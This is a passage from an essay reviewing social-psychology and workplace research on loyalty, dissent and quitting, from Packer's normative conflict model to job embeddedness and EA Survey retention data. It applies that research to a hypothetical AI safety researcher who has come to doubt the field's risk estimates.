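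Gutworth illustrates the model with research on how Catholics responded to the revelations of sexual abuse by priests. Some left, disgusted that the Church had known and done nothing. Others founded an organisation to change how the Church was run, and the people who identified most strongly as Catholics were the ones who pressed for reform. The reformers are a good example of loyal dissent, but they still wanted to be Catholics. A better comparison for Ines is a Catholic who had stopped believing in God and so would have had less reason to try to reform the Church.

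Packer and Miners (2014), in *Tough Love*, later gave the model more possible outcomes. Members now weigh the costs and benefits of speaking, strong identifiers mainly for the group and weak identifiers mainly for themselves. This gives eight responses:

| | Strong identifiers | Weak identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| See a conflict and challenge the norm | Dissent for the group's sake | Dissent for personal reasons |
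| See a conflict and don't challenge it | Uneasy conformity | Disengagement |
| See little conflict and follow the norm | Loyal conformity | Strategic conformity |
| See little conflict and don't follow the norm | Strategic nonconformity | Indifference |

*Uneasy conformity* is the closest thing in this literature to silent staying. The member cares about the group and thinks it is making a mistake, but goes along because the downsides of dissent are too great. So the model allows a strongly attached doubter to speak or to keep quiet. This makes it more realistic than the simple version but also harder to refute, because researchers can call Ines a loyal dissenter if she speaks and attribute her silence to the downsides if she doesn't. Barry's complaint about loyalty applies here too, unless researchers measure the downsides before they see what people do.

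### Students against their university

The experiments mostly concern the top row of the table. In *Avoiding groupthink*, Packer (2009) asked whether students would publicly express a worry about a problem in their group, and whether expecting others to agree made a difference. Strong identifiers who were privately worried voiced more concern in public whether or not they expected support, while weak identifiers tended to stay silent. If that held in AI safety offices, Ines's belief that she is the only doubter at work wouldn't keep her quiet, provided she identified strongly and thought the problem hurt the group.

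Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, reported four studies. In one, they asked people about past disagreements in their groups, and those who identified strongly with their group said they had spoken up for its good. People may flatter themselves when they remember their motives, so the experiments are more useful. In one experiment, they told students at the University of Toronto that most students there were fairly relaxed about plagiarism. They asked some to think about how this could harm the university and others about how it could harm individuals. The students then rated how serious plagiarism was and how willing they were to oppose it, for instance by writing to a student newspaper. Students who identified strongly with the university were more willing to dissent than those who identified weakly after thinking about harm to the university, but not after thinking about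 harm to individuals.

In *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent* (2010), Packer combined part of the plagiarism data with a parallel experiment in which the supposed majority wanted limits on free speech on campus, for a total of 145 students. Identification and willingness to dissent were each scored from 1 to 6. After students thought about harm to the group, each extra point of identification was associated with 0.31 points more willingness to dissent. After they thought about harm to individuals, each extra point of identification was associated with 0.15 points less, which was not reliably different from zero.

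A student who scored 5 on identification would therefore be about 0.9 points more willing to dissent than one who scored 2, if both had been thinking about the group. The difference is real but modest, and because the two datasets overlap, it isn't an independent replication.

Which kind of harm doubters have in mind may matter a great deal. With the same 1% estimate of the danger, Ines could think "I am wasting my career", which is a harm to her, or "We are wasting money that could have bought bednets", which is a harm to effective altruism's own aims. Identification did not make students more willing to speak about harm to individuals, and the experiments suggest that attachment would encourage Ines to speak only if she thought about the harm to the movement's aims. Someone deciding whether to change jobs probably spends more time thinking about the harm to themselves.

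Packer's 2010 paper also includes an experiment in which identification made no difference. In it, 33 students at Ohio State University believed they were in an online chat room with three others. A computer supplied the others' enthusiastic views on alcohol, including one that began "drinking rocks!!!" About a third of the students disagreed. Strong identifiers were no more likely to disagree than weak ones, which did not surprise Packer, because nobody had asked these students to think about harm to the university. With so few students, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

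In that chat room, students who were both conscientious and open to new ideas were about as likely to disagree as not, while everyone else usually held back. Such people were also more willing to dissent in the larger experiment, regardless of which kind of harm they had considered or how strongly they identified with the group. Communities built around reasoning and unusual ideas probably attract more people like this than most groups do, so frequent argument on LessWrong could reflect who joins rather than the effect of belonging.

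### Would an overestimate look harmful?

Packer and his colleagues chose norms that a student could easily see as bad for a university. If everyone copies their essays, the degree loses its value. The harm of overestimating the danger from AI is harder to see from inside an AI safety organisation.

At Ines's non-profit, a high estimate of the risk helps to raise money and attract good staff. If everyone there believed the risk was 20% when it was really 1%, the organisation might do very well for years. A colleague could even agree that the figure was too high but defend it as a prudent error, because a false alarm wastes money and careers, while missing a real danger could be fatal. That colleague would think Ines was harming the group if she told the funders that 1% was closer. So someone who identified strongly with the non-profit could seriously doubt its estimate without experiencing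 the kind of normative conflict that leads to dissent.

Someone who identified mainly with effective altruism should find the harm easier to see. Asking Ines how strongly she identifies with "the community" would be too vague, because strong attachment to the movement could push her to speak while strong attachment to her employer could keep her quiet. If one question combined the two, attachment might appear to have no effect.

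She could also present the overestimate as a danger to the cause. If the field predicts catastrophe within five years and none comes, the public may ignore a later and better warning. Even a colleague who believes the 20% figure can see that as a harm to the group. I expect a doubter who argued this way would get a better hearing than one who called the work pointless, though she would be leaving out most of what she thinks.

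How far ahead people are thinking may affect which harms they notice. *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* treats dissent as a conflict between keeping a group stable now and improving it in the long run, and suggests that people who identify strongly with the group can want either. In two experiments, strong identifiers were more willing to dissent when they were in an abstract, long-term frame of mind. Effective altruists are used to thinking about the distant future, which could make them more willing to dissent. But Ines may also have a test to finish by Friday and a grant report due at the end of the month, which could keep her focused on the short term.

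### Doubts that please the other side

Ines's doubt also differs from concern about plagiarism because many of the people who already share it are her colleagues' opponents. Some people who want AI companies left alone, for example, also say the risk of extinction is tiny. *Social Identity and Dissent* reports experiments with left-leaning and right-leaning Israelis that suggest why this matters. Participants who identified strongly with their side were more willing to break its norms when doing so set them further against the other side. Participants punished deviations more heavily when they agreed with the other side, especially if the participants identified strongly with their own. They also expected heavier punishment for such deviations, with little difference between strong and weak identifiers.

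In AI safety, this would make some disagreements much easier to voice than others. A colleague of Ines who moved from 20% to 60% would be further from the office norm than she is at 1%, but only she would have moved towards the sceptics. If the Israeli pattern holds, he will expect less trouble than she does. A newcomer could then hear many people say the organisation isn't alarmed enough and almost nobody say it is too alarmed, even if the two opinions were equally common.

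People will also accept losses on their own side to avoid helping their opponents. In *Individuals prefer to harm their own group rather than help an opposing group*, participants in disputes such as abortion chose between adding a dollar to a donation for the other side and taking a dollar from a donation for their own. They consistently avoided supporting the other side. By loose analogy, Ines might let her work decline quietly rather than publish an essay that opponents of AI regulation would quote for years.

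According to *Redefining Loyalty*, groups are most likely to reject members who depart from their norms when the departure looks selfish or when the group feels insecure about its standing. A researcher who announced her doubts in the same week as a job offer might look selfish, even though the pay was similar.

### Groups that expect criticism

All this assumes that the group's norm is agreement. The rationalist community's professed norm is to admire people who change their minds for good reasons, so a member who identifies strongly with the community and argues with everyone is following its norm.

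Postmes, Spears and Cihangir tested such norms in *Quality of Decision Making and Group Norms* (2001). They led some groups to develop a norm of consensus and others a norm of critical thought, then had each group make a decision for which its members held different pieces of information. The critical groups made better decisions, while the consensus groups put more value on information that everybody already had. The norm had no such effect on people who decided alone, so it seems to have worked by changing how group members used one another's knowledge.

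This is encouraging for rationalists, because a doubter often has information that nobody else has. Ines, for example, may have run enough tests to know how rarely they find anything. But the people in the experiment were solving a shared problem, and they had no reason to feel threatened by a better answer or to fear that one member's information would show the group shouldn't exist.

A norm of criticism may also cover some subjects better than others. Earlier research on norms suggests that groups punish dissenters more as agreement among the other members becomes stronger. *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus* predicts that when members contribute to a particular decision, the response to dissent should follow a curve as consensus strengthens instead of getting steadily harsher. If both are right, colleagues could welcome Ines's objections to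 next month's test plan and still dislike hearing that they overestimate the danger. A group that regularly argued about test plans could then sincerely think of itself as open to criticism.

People can change their minds about AI risk in either direction. Someone who becomes more worried shows an open mind but also agrees with colleagues, so a fair test of whether rationalists admire changes of mind would compare how they treat equally good arguments for raising and lowering an estimate of the risk.

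### Replications, and what the students didn't face

Researchers have found parts of the normative conflict pattern outside Packer's own experiments. In Gutworth's survey, attached employees who saw more wrong with their workplace's norms broke more rules to help the organisation, co-workers or customers. Less attached employees who saw more wrong made less effort or took things from work. This supports the split between dissent and disengagement, but an employee can break a rule to help a customer without telling the manager that the rule is bad. *Loyal rebels?* (2017) found that working adults who identified with their organisation did more of this constructive rule-breaking only when the conflict caused them a lot of discomfort. If Ines had stopped being troubled by her 1%, she might therefore feel little urge to do anything.

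The participants in a study of Republicans were more like real doubters, because they already disagreed with their group. Among those who disagreed with their party's usual view of Obamacare, people who identified strongly with the party were more willing to dissent than people who identified weakly, but only if they were worried about the group's future. The researchers found the same pattern when they induced the worry themselves and asked about sending ground troops abroad to fight terrorism.

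Bükün's (2021) doctoral thesis on emotions and identification in dissent, *Duyguların ve Grup Kimliği ile Özdeşimin Grup Normlarına Muhalefetteki Rolü*, tested the model with 362 staff and 282 students at a Turkish university. People who thought a norm threatened the university's image experienced more conflict with that norm, and those who felt anger and shame were less willing to conform to it. Bükün had expected a threat to the group's image to produce more conflict in strong identifiers than in weak ones, but found no significant effect of this kind. This counts somewhat against the idea that attached members are especially alert to problems in their group, though it doesn't show that they miss them.

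In many of these studies, people reported what they would do, which can be a poor guide to what they do. Hornsey, Smith and Begg found in 2007 that people with strong moral convictions intended to defy a group norm but did not actually defy it. Packer observed real comments in the chat room, but he warned that its relative anonymity might have made disagreement easier. A student who criticises drinking to three strangers risks a rude reply, while Ines risks her salary, her references and her standing with people she will see at breakfast. Employees give similar risks among their reasons for keeping quiet at work.

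The experiments also separate leaving from arguing, though someone in AI safety work faces both choices at once. Van Vugt and Hart's students could leave but had no chance to argue, while Packer's could argue but had no offer from another university. An experiment that offered both choices to people who already knew and liked one another would be a much better test of Hirschman's theory. It could also let them leave with a friend. *From Fault Line to Group Fission* (2006) criticizes psychologists for studying almost exclusively why people leave groups one at a time. Barnett left Epoch with two colleagues, and someone who can leave with her closest allies gives up much less of what might otherwise have kept her there.

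## Workplace studies of loyalty, voice and ties

Researchers who survey employees usually find that people attached to their employer are less likely to leave. They disagree about whether attached employees speak up more than others, largely because they count different things as speaking up. Unlike the students in the experiments, these employees had salaries and references to lose. But Ines has stopped believing in the purpose of her work, and probably very few of these employees had, even if they were angry with their managers.

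### Filing a grievance and having a word

The least encouraging result for Hirschman comes from a large telecommunications company with a unionised workforce. *Loyalty, Voice, and Intent to Exit a Union Firm* (Boroff and Lewin, 1997) used 1991 data on employees below management level and measured voice by how often they filed grievances (formal complaints). Among employees who said the company had treated them unfairly at some time, the more loyal ones filed fewer grievances and were less inclined to leave. Both associations were strong. Boroff and Lewin concluded that loyal employees who had been treated unfairly mostly responded by "suffering in silence".

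Comparing only people who had something to complain about was sensible, since loyal employees might otherwise file fewer grievances just because the company treats them better. But "unfairly at some time" covers both a rude remark and a lost promotion, so the loyal employees may still have had milder complaints. Some of the less loyal employees may also have been loyal until they filed a grievance and lost.

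Boroff and Lewin's measure would have missed a loyal engineer who complained to his manager in private but filed no grievance. Olson-Buchanan and Boswell (2002) surveyed 452 university staff for *The role of employee loyalty and formality in voicing discontent* and found that more loyal employees favoured less formal ways of raising a dispute. Employees who used informal methods also did less job-hunting and had less intention of quitting.

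The choice of measure can change whether loyal employees appear to speak up more or less than detached ones. Suppose 100 loyal and 100 detached employees all have the same complaint. Ten of the loyal employees file a grievance and 50 others talk to the manager, while 30 of the detached employees file a grievance and 20 others talk to the manager. A researcher who counts only grievances will find that loyal employees speak up a third as often as detached ones. A researcher who counts both will find that 60 loyal employees and 50 detached ones spoke up, and will think Hirschman was right.

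Ines's non-profit probably has no grievance procedure for staff who don't believe in its mission. The nearest equivalent is a signed public post, which, like a grievance, goes on the record and is hard to take back. Measuring dissent in AI safety by counting such posts could therefore miss most of what strongly attached people say, because they may be saying it privately to one colleague.

### Emotional and calculated attachment

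The kind of attachment employees have also seems to affect how they raise concerns. Luchak (2003), in *What Kind of Voice Do Loyal Employees Use?*, surveyed employees of a large Canadian utility and distinguished emotional attachment to the organisation from attachment based on rational calculation. Emotionally attached employees were more likely to raise a matter themselves (direct voice) and less likely to go through a representative. Employees with calculated attachments were more likely to use representatives.

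This fits Boroff and Lewin's result fairly well. A loyal employee who dislikes formal procedures but talks freely to her boss would file few grievances at the telecommunications company and often use direct voice at the utility.

If the pattern holds in AI safety, Ines would take her 1% estimate to the director herself if she loved her non-profit. If she stayed for a cheap room and useful contacts, she would prefer somebody else to raise it, perhaps a board member who could leave her name out. Without a go-between she trusted, she might say nothing. So a field whose members stay mainly because they would lose too much by leaving needs confidential channels more than one whose members stay out of affection.

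*Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) examined what predicts "improvement-oriented" voice directed at superiors, such as suggesting a better way to run the kitchen, among 499 restaurant managers. Managers who were more inclined to leave spoke up less, but emotional commitment to the organisation did not predict how much they spoke up. Intention to leave also helped to explain why managers with abusive superiors spoke up less, since they were more inclined to leave.

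Burris and colleagues may have found no effect of commitment because making suggestions is part of a restaurant manager's job, so attachment makes less difference to whether managers do it. This explanation is a guess, and the result should make us less confident that warm feelings alone will lead a doubter to speak up.

### Having an offer and deciding to take it

In Hirschman's sequence, a member argues, threatens to leave and finally leaves. If people speak less once they intend to leave, this sequence omits a quieter period before the exit. However, *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (1988) reports that better alternatives elsewhere encouraged both exit and voice, and discouraged loyalty in the sense of waiting patiently for improvement.

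The two findings are compatible if having an offer affects people differently from having decided to accept it. Once the hospital company offers Ines a job, she can state her doubt more safely, because she has another job to go to if the conversation ends badly. Once she has privately decided to accept, she has little reason to spend her last six weeks arguing about a mission she is about to leave, and good reason to part on friendly terms. She may be most candid only during the few days she spends deciding. A director who wants to hear from people like Ines would therefore do better to ask well before the exit interview.

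The director may notice that something is wrong before Ines resigns. For *Pre-Quitting Behaviors*, Gardner, Van Iddekinge and Hom asked employees who had left, and their managers, how people behave before they quit. They used the answers to build a measure that predicted who would later quit, even after accounting for the usual predictors. People can show these signs without knowing it. But the director would learn only that Ines was leaving, not why, and might offer her a raise when she was leaving because her estimate of the danger had changed.

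### Inside trade unions

A trade union is closer to AI safety than a telephone company is, because many of its members joined for a cause and may feel that criticising the union betrays that cause. Researchers usually treat unions as a channel for workers' complaints to employers, but Buttigieg, Deery and Iverson (2014), in *Voice within trade unions?*, tested Hirschman's claim about loyalty and voice on unions themselves. Gahan (2012), in *Voice Within Voice*, surveyed members of an Australian union about how they would respond if it dissatisfied them. Members were more willing to complain to the union directly if they were more loyal to it, held a collectivist ideology, or thought it gave them chances to speak and responded when they did.

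Neither how useful members found the union nor how well they felt it supported them predicted this willingness. Belief in the cause and attachment to the organisation seem to have mattered more than benefits received. This fits Hirschman's theory better than the grievance records do, although members only told Gahan what they were willing to do and may not have done it.

The result is more ambiguous for Ines. She may still be loyal to her colleagues, but she has lost the belief that corresponds to collectivist ideology, one of the factors associated with willingness to speak. Losing faith in the cause may remove part of her motive for arguing with the people working on it.

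### What people don't tell their bosses

The kind of disagreement matters as much as the channel used to express it. Michael Barry and Adrian Wilkinson, in *Employee Voice, Psychologisation and HRM*, trace how the meaning of voice has changed. Hirschman used the word for a way to remedy dissatisfaction. Researchers in organisational behaviour redefined it from the 1990s, and many now use it for helpful suggestions like those the restaurant managers made. An employee who loves the company and proposes a new filing system is using voice in the later sense but not really in Hirschman's.

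People file grievances about unfair treatment, and a proposal for a better test would count as a helpful suggestion. None of these surveys measured anything like telling colleagues that the danger is one-twentieth as large as they believe.

Employees often keep quiet even about ordinary subjects. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in various industries about what they would not raise with their bosses. The employees had been in their jobs for four years on average, as long as Ines has. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, silence about problems at work was very common among them. Milliken and colleagues also review older research in which employees told their superiors less when they hoped to rise in the organisation or did not trust their supervisor. Ines could keep quiet for either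 reason, for example because she wanted to run the testing team one day, whatever she felt about effective altruism.

### Links, fit and sacrifice

Feelings about an employer explain surprisingly little about who quits. Mitchell, Holtom and colleagues (2001), in *Why People Stay*, cite reviews in which attitudes such as job satisfaction accounted for only about 4 to 5% of the variation in leaving. They proposed that people also stay because they are stuck in a web of connections, and called this *job embeddedness*. It has three components, each with a side at work and a side outside it:

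| | At work | Outside work |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Colleagues, teams and committees | Family, nearby friends, a house |
| Fit | Whether the job and its culture suit the person | Whether the place suits the person |
| Sacrifice | Pay, perks, status and interesting projects the person would lose | A safe neighbourhood, an easy commute, local respect |

Links are connections, regardless of how warmly a person feels about them. Mitchell and colleagues found almost no correlation between links at work and job satisfaction, 0.03 in one sample and 0.10 in the other. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Someone on four committees can therefore have many links at a job she dislikes.

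They tested the idea in 1998 at a grocery chain and a hospital, when work was easy to find. They surveyed 177 grocery employees and 208 hospital employees whom they could identify, and checked a year later who had quit. They then contacted as many leavers as they could and dropped three from the grocery chain who felt they had been pushed out. About 10% of the grocery employees and 13% of the hospital employees had left by choice. More embedded employees left less often, with a correlation between embeddedness and leaving of −0.24 at the grocery chain and −0.25 at the hospital.

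Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether embeddedness improved predictions after accounting for satisfaction, commitment, job-hunting and perceived alternatives. It did at the hospital. At the grocery chain, the improvement was small and fell just short of statistical significance, even with a test that looked only for an effect in the predicted direction. They admit that the gains were not very large.

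Doubt complicates the model because it directly lowers fit. As Ines moved from 20% to 1%, her values and plans stopped matching the job, though she had as many friends there as before. Mitchell and colleagues average the components with equal weight, so she would get a middling score that hid strong reasons both to stay and to leave. They also mention a study in which people whose values did not match their organisation's left slightly faster than others, but only after 20 months. A researcher who surveyed Ines once, soon after she changed her mind, might conclude that the mismatch had no effect.

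### How well ties predict resignations

Later studies have confirmed that embedded people leave less often. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *When and how is job embeddedness predictive of turnover?*, combined 65 samples with 42,907 people and found that embeddedness at work and outside it both went with less leaving. *Decoding Job Embeddedness*, a newer meta-analysis, covers 250 articles and 111,592 people. It gives these average correlations:

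| | Embeddedness at work | Embeddedness outside work |
|---|---|---|
| Identification with the organisation | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Job-hunting | −0.37 | −0.16 |
| Intention to leave | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Leaving by choice | −0.20 | −0.06 |

Embeddedness predicts whether people intend to leave a job much better than it predicts whether they actually leave. This may be partly because people often report their ties and their plans in the same questionnaire and in the same mood. Resigning also depends on events, such as whether a suitable job turns up. Researchers who ask AI safety staff only whether they plan to stay will therefore probably overestimate how much ties keep people in their jobs.

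Even a correlation as small as −0.20 can matter over several years. If 13% of an organisation's staff leave by choice each year, as at the hospital, and embeddedness follows a bell curve, about 8% of the more embedded half would leave in a year, compared with about 18% of the less embedded half. At those rates, roughly two-thirds of the more embedded half would still be there after five years, but little more than a third of the less embedded half. For embeddedness outside work, the yearly figures would be about 11% and 15%.

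Both meta-analyses use embeddedness as the predictor, so these correlations do not measure the effect of identification on quitting. Identification has a correlation of 0.70 with embeddedness at work, which has a correlation of −0.20 with leaving. If identification predicted leaving only through embeddedness, its correlation with leaving would be 0.70 × −0.20, or −0.14. Without that assumption, the two figures are compatible with any correlation from −0.84 to 0.56, so strong identifiers could be much less likely to leave than others, or even more likely.

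Mitchell and colleagues distinguish identification from fit. Fit means that a person suits a place, while researchers typically measure identification with questions such as whether criticism of an organisation feels like a personal insult. Ines might feel insulted when a newspaper mocks effective altruism and still think she is in the wrong job.

Embedded employees also seem to speak up more. *Decoding Job Embeddedness* reports a correlation of 0.38 between embeddedness at work and voice, which looks like good support for Hirschman. According to the meta-analysis, however, they may do so partly to protect their position, by showing that they are useful. People with that motive would offer suggestions that their colleagues welcome, and would have good reason to keep a 1% estimate to themselves.

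AI safety staff may not resemble the average employee in these studies. The link between embeddedness and leaving was stronger in samples with fewer married people and weaker in more individualistic countries. In a young, unmarried workforce in California, these two effects could cancel out.

### When housemates are colleagues

Ines's home life may matter more than the tiny correlation between leaving and embeddedness outside work suggests. Most people can change jobs without disturbing their home life. All the leavers whom Mitchell and colleagues managed to contact had stayed in the area, presumably with the same friends and the same house. In a community where colleagues live together, resigning could put someone's home at risk even if she stayed in the area.

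Tomas, an invented colleague of Ines, has the same doubts and the same offer from the hospital company, but he lives with nurses and teachers. On the scale used earlier, on which Ines's AI safety work loses 10 points of value a year, his friendships at work are worth 10 points and those at home are worth 20. If he resigns, he loses the 10 but keeps the 20, because his friendships at home don't depend on his job. His ties therefore delay his resignation by one year.

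Ines's housemates are her colleagues, so she has one set of friends, worth 30 points to her. If they take her resignation well, she loses almost nothing, because she will still see them at breakfast. If they take it badly, she could lose all 30. Let *q* be the chance that they take it badly:

expected loss = 30*q*, so delay = 30*q* ÷ 10 = 3*q* years.

If *q* is 10%, her ties delay her by less than four months, much less than Tomas's delay him. If it is 50%, they delay her by a year and a half. Their delays are equal when *q* is one in three. Living with colleagues can therefore make it easier or harder to leave, depending on how people treat those who do. The calculation treats a small chance of losing everything as no worse than a certain small loss, so someone who strongly dislikes risking her home would stay longer than these figures suggest.

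The standard questionnaire probably wouldn't capture this difference, because it scores ties at work and ties outside work separately and then averages them. Ines and Tomas could get the same score. Researchers studying AI safety staff would have to ask them how many of their closest friends are colleagues, and whether those friendships would last if they left.

Ines cannot easily find out what *q* is. Asking her housemates whether they would still want her around after she quit would reveal most of what she was keeping secret. She may believe for years that *q* is 50% when it is actually 5%. Tomas can test the reaction at work without risking his home life, but anything Ines tells her director may reach her housemates the same day.

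Ines could learn a lot by watching someone else resign. In *Turnover Contagion*, Felps, Mitchell and colleagues studied 45 branches of a regional bank and 1,038 departments of a hospitality firm. They found that coworkers' embeddedness and job-hunting helped explain whether a person quit, beyond what other predictors explained. The same could happen in a shared house. Ines would lower her estimate of *q* if one housemate left for a software company and remained welcome at dinner, and raise it if the others slowly stopped inviting him.

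Mitchell and colleagues point out that ties can also help people leave, because well-connected people hear about vacancies and get unsolicited offers. Ines's friends mostly know about jobs in AI safety, so these friendships could make it easier for her to change employers but harder to leave the field. Researchers have begun to measure embeddedness in an occupation separately from embeddedness in a job. *Decoding Job Embeddedness* reports a correlation of −0.30 between occupational embeddedness and intention to leave.

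### Pay, offers and people who would have stayed anyway

People who are loyal to an employer may also have good salaries or nowhere else to go, so loyalty may not be why they stay. Research on unions has faced a similar problem. Unionised workers quit less often than others, and one popular explanation is that a union lets them complain instead of leaving. Delery, Gupta and colleagues report that Freeman still found an effect of unions after accounting for wages. But in their own study of trucking firms, the link between unions and fewer quits was no longer statistically reliable once they accounted for pay and benefits, so the drivers may have stayed for the money.

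Outside offers can create an even more convincing false impression that identification reduces quitting. In a hypothetical group of 100 strong and 100 weak identifiers in AI safety, identification has no effect on quitting. Each year, 25% of people with an outside offer quit, compared with 5% of people without one. If 20 of the strong identifiers and 60 of the weak ones have offers, 9 strong identifiers and 17 weak ones will quit that year. A researcher who did not ask about offers would conclude that identity nearly halves resignations.

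Comparing only people who have offers would remove the illusion, but it could also hide a real effect. People rarely get offers unless they look, and embedded people look less. If attachment to the community keeps Ines from reading job advertisements, her lack of an offer is partly a result of that attachment. A study that treated the two as unrelated would underestimate the effect of loyalty.

Unsolicited job offers would be a fairer test. Such offers are what turnover researchers call *shocks*, jarring events that make someone start thinking about quitting. Holtom and Inderrieden report that in one study, a shock rather than a build-up of dissatisfaction came immediately before more than 60% of voluntary departures. If recruiters from a hospital company offered a job to 50 doubters who had not been looking for one, researchers could see whether the strong identifiers turned it down more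 often. They would still need to know the salary and how many of the 50 would have to move house.

Even then, the people who join a close community may already be the kind who stay. *A Fixed Effect Logit Model of the Impact Of Unionism on Quits* examines the same problem for unions, which might reduce quitting or might just recruit workers who seldom quit. Its statistical method is designed to separate the union's influence from a worker's own lasting tendency to quit. Most of the link between unions and less quitting came from unions changing what workers did, which supports Hirschman's side of the argument more than the trucking study does.

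Researchers could apply the method to AI safety by following the same people as they moved into and out of shared houses with colleagues. Restlessness could not explain a change, because a restless person would be restless throughout. But people choose when to move, and someone who has just decided to spend ten more years in AI safety may move in with colleagues for that reason. It would then look as if the house had kept her in the field.

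## Surveys of effective altruists before and after FTX

Effective altruists mention friends more than anything else when they explain what keeps them in the community. After FTX collapsed, many stopped using the movement's name, but few reported giving up its work. Both findings fit the idea that social ties keep people in a group they are unhappy with. However, nearly everyone who answered the surveys was still in touch with the community, and the researchers asked about leaving the community rather than leaving a job. They would count someone who quit an AI safety job but kept going to effective altruist meetups as having stayed.

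### Friends as a reason to stay and to leave

Most of the figures come from the EA Survey, a questionnaire that effective altruists have answered in most years since 2014. In 2019, 1,746 respondents chose up to three factors that were important for keeping them in the movement. Personal contacts were the most common choice (43%), ahead of local groups (27%) and the blog Slate Star Codex (21%). Highly engaged respondents favoured personal contacts by an even wider margin, while less engaged respondents were more likely than highly engaged ones to choose blogs or donating.

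The 2019 respondents also answered questions about people who had left, though only 27% knew someone who had once been engaged and no longer was. When asked to pick reasons from a list, 31% of those who described such a person chose a lack of interest in the ideas, 30% chose bad experiences with other effective altruists, and 25% chose a lack of friends or community. If the person who left had been highly engaged, respondents were more likely to cite bad experiences and less likely to cite a lack of interest. Social ties can therefore keep people in the community or, when relationships go bad, push them out.

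These accounts are second-hand, and friends are probably more likely to notice and report a quarrel than a fall in someone's estimate of the danger from 20% to 1%. Respondents were also more likely to say they didn't know why someone had left if that person had been highly engaged.

People with many friends in the community have usually seen someone leave it. Among respondents who knew more than ten effective altruists well enough to ask a favour, 72% knew someone who had left, compared with 2% of those who knew none that well. Ines therefore probably knows of at least one departure that could help her guess how her housemates would treat her if she left.

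Interviews with organisers suggest similar reasons for staying but rather different reasons for leaving. For *Retention in EA*, West (2021) spoke to about 20 people whom colleagues at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, and others had recommended for their knowledge of retention. Most ran local groups outside universities. Without prompting, 12 named friends and community as a reason people stay, seven named career benefits and six named wanting to have an impact. The most common reason for leaving, which 11 mentioned, was that people couldn't find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned poor cultural fit, personal conflict or disagreement about causes, but only one of the nine meant disagreement about causes. One interviewee thought that conflict is almost always part of the reason when a heavily engaged person leaves.

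Most of these leavers seem quite unlike Ines, who found a way to contribute and is paid for it. Hardly anyone described a person who had lost faith in a cause. This may be rare, or local group organisers may not hear about it when it happens. David Moss, who works on the EA Survey, commented that it was unclear how representative West's interviewees were, or whether anyone knows much about what keeps people in the movement.

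West also collected research on other movements, some of it on identity. In a study of people who limited the animal products they ate, those who had kept it up were more likely than those who had stopped to have joined a vegetarian or vegan group and to describe the diet as part of their identity. But people who resume eating meat are unlikely to keep thinking of themselves as vegetarians, so the change in identity may have followed the change in diet. In a study of Freedom Summer, the American civil rights campaign of 1964, people who took part had stronger and more extensive ties to other participants than people who withdrew. This is better evidence for the role of ties than the diet study is for the role of identity, although joining a dangerous campaign for one summer is different from staying in an office job for years.

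### How long people stay

A researcher working with the 2018 EA Survey gave three estimates of how long people stay in the movement. The first, based on matching email addresses, found that 15% of the people who identified as effective altruists and gave an address in 2015 responded from the same address in 2018. This figure is probably much too low, since many of the others had presumably changed their address or skipped the survey.

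For the second estimate, the researcher compared the number of people who took the survey in 2015 with the number who took it in 2018 and said they had joined by 2015. If 1,000 people had answered in 2015 and 600 people in 2018 said they had joined by 2015, retention would be 60%. The actual numbers also suggested about 60% after four or five years. This method can overestimate retention, because a person who joined in 2014 but first took the survey in 2018 can offset someone who left. A commenter pointed out that people who stay but skip the later survey cause the opposite error, so the two may roughly cancel.

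The third estimate came from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away part of their income. In 2014, the organisation reported that 5.8% of members a year stopped donating or stopped replying. If that rate continued for five years, the share remaining would be:

0.942⁵ = 0.74, or 74%.

The researcher thought the true figure was closest to 60%, which would mean 10% to 12% leave each year. Employees at the grocery chain and the hospital that Mitchell and colleagues studied left by choice at about the same rate. Effective altruism therefore looks no harder to leave than those jobs, although many survey respondents only read articles and donate, so they can leave without losing a friend or a pay cheque.

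The researcher guessed that most departures have mundane causes, such as graduating, having a child or moving to another town. As an example, he said he had identified strongly with the atheist movement from 2009 to 2011 but lost interest when he discovered effective altruism. When a reader asked whether his beliefs had changed too, he replied that they had to some extent, since he no longer thought it important to reduce the influence of religion. Many people whose friends say they lost interest in effective altruism could likewise have partly stopped believing in it.

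### Concern after the collapse

FTX's collapse in November 2022 damaged the community's reputation and finances, which gave respondents new reasons to dislike it, but the collapse had no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous. Ines is in the opposite position, since she no longer believes in the danger but has kept her friends. The surveys can show what believers give up when their community embarrasses them, which helps separate the effective altruist label from AI safety work. They can't show what happens when people stop believing in the danger first.

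*FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people who answered questions from Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the EA Survey, in December 2022. The group had launched the 2022 EA Survey before FTX collapsed, and it added questions about FTX in December. 1,012 people answered these as part of the main survey, and 300 answered them separately.

Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10, both at the time of the survey and as they remembered it from the start of November. The later rating was 0.54 points lower on average. Most agreed that the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations (58%) and about the community and its norms (55%), and 48% had concerns about the organisations' leaders. Only 25% had concerns about effective altruism's principles. On the whole, respondents still accepted the philosophy, so they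 had lost little of their reason to do the work.

Members of the movement disagreed about whether the drop in satisfaction was small or large. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) quotes West, by then interim head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, saying that the crash hadn't affected sentiment towards the movement very much. Other members thought that half a point or more was a large drop on a ten-point scale, and pointed out that about 30% of respondents had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders.

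Faulty memory is another problem. A year later, researchers asked a smaller group how satisfied they had been shortly after the collapse. Those they could match to the earlier survey remembered an average of 6.9, but had given an average of 7.4 at the time. This half-point difference is about as large as the 0.54-point drop that Rethink Priorities reported. Respondents may have been thinking of a later, gloomier month, but it would still be unwise to rely on the exact size of the drop.

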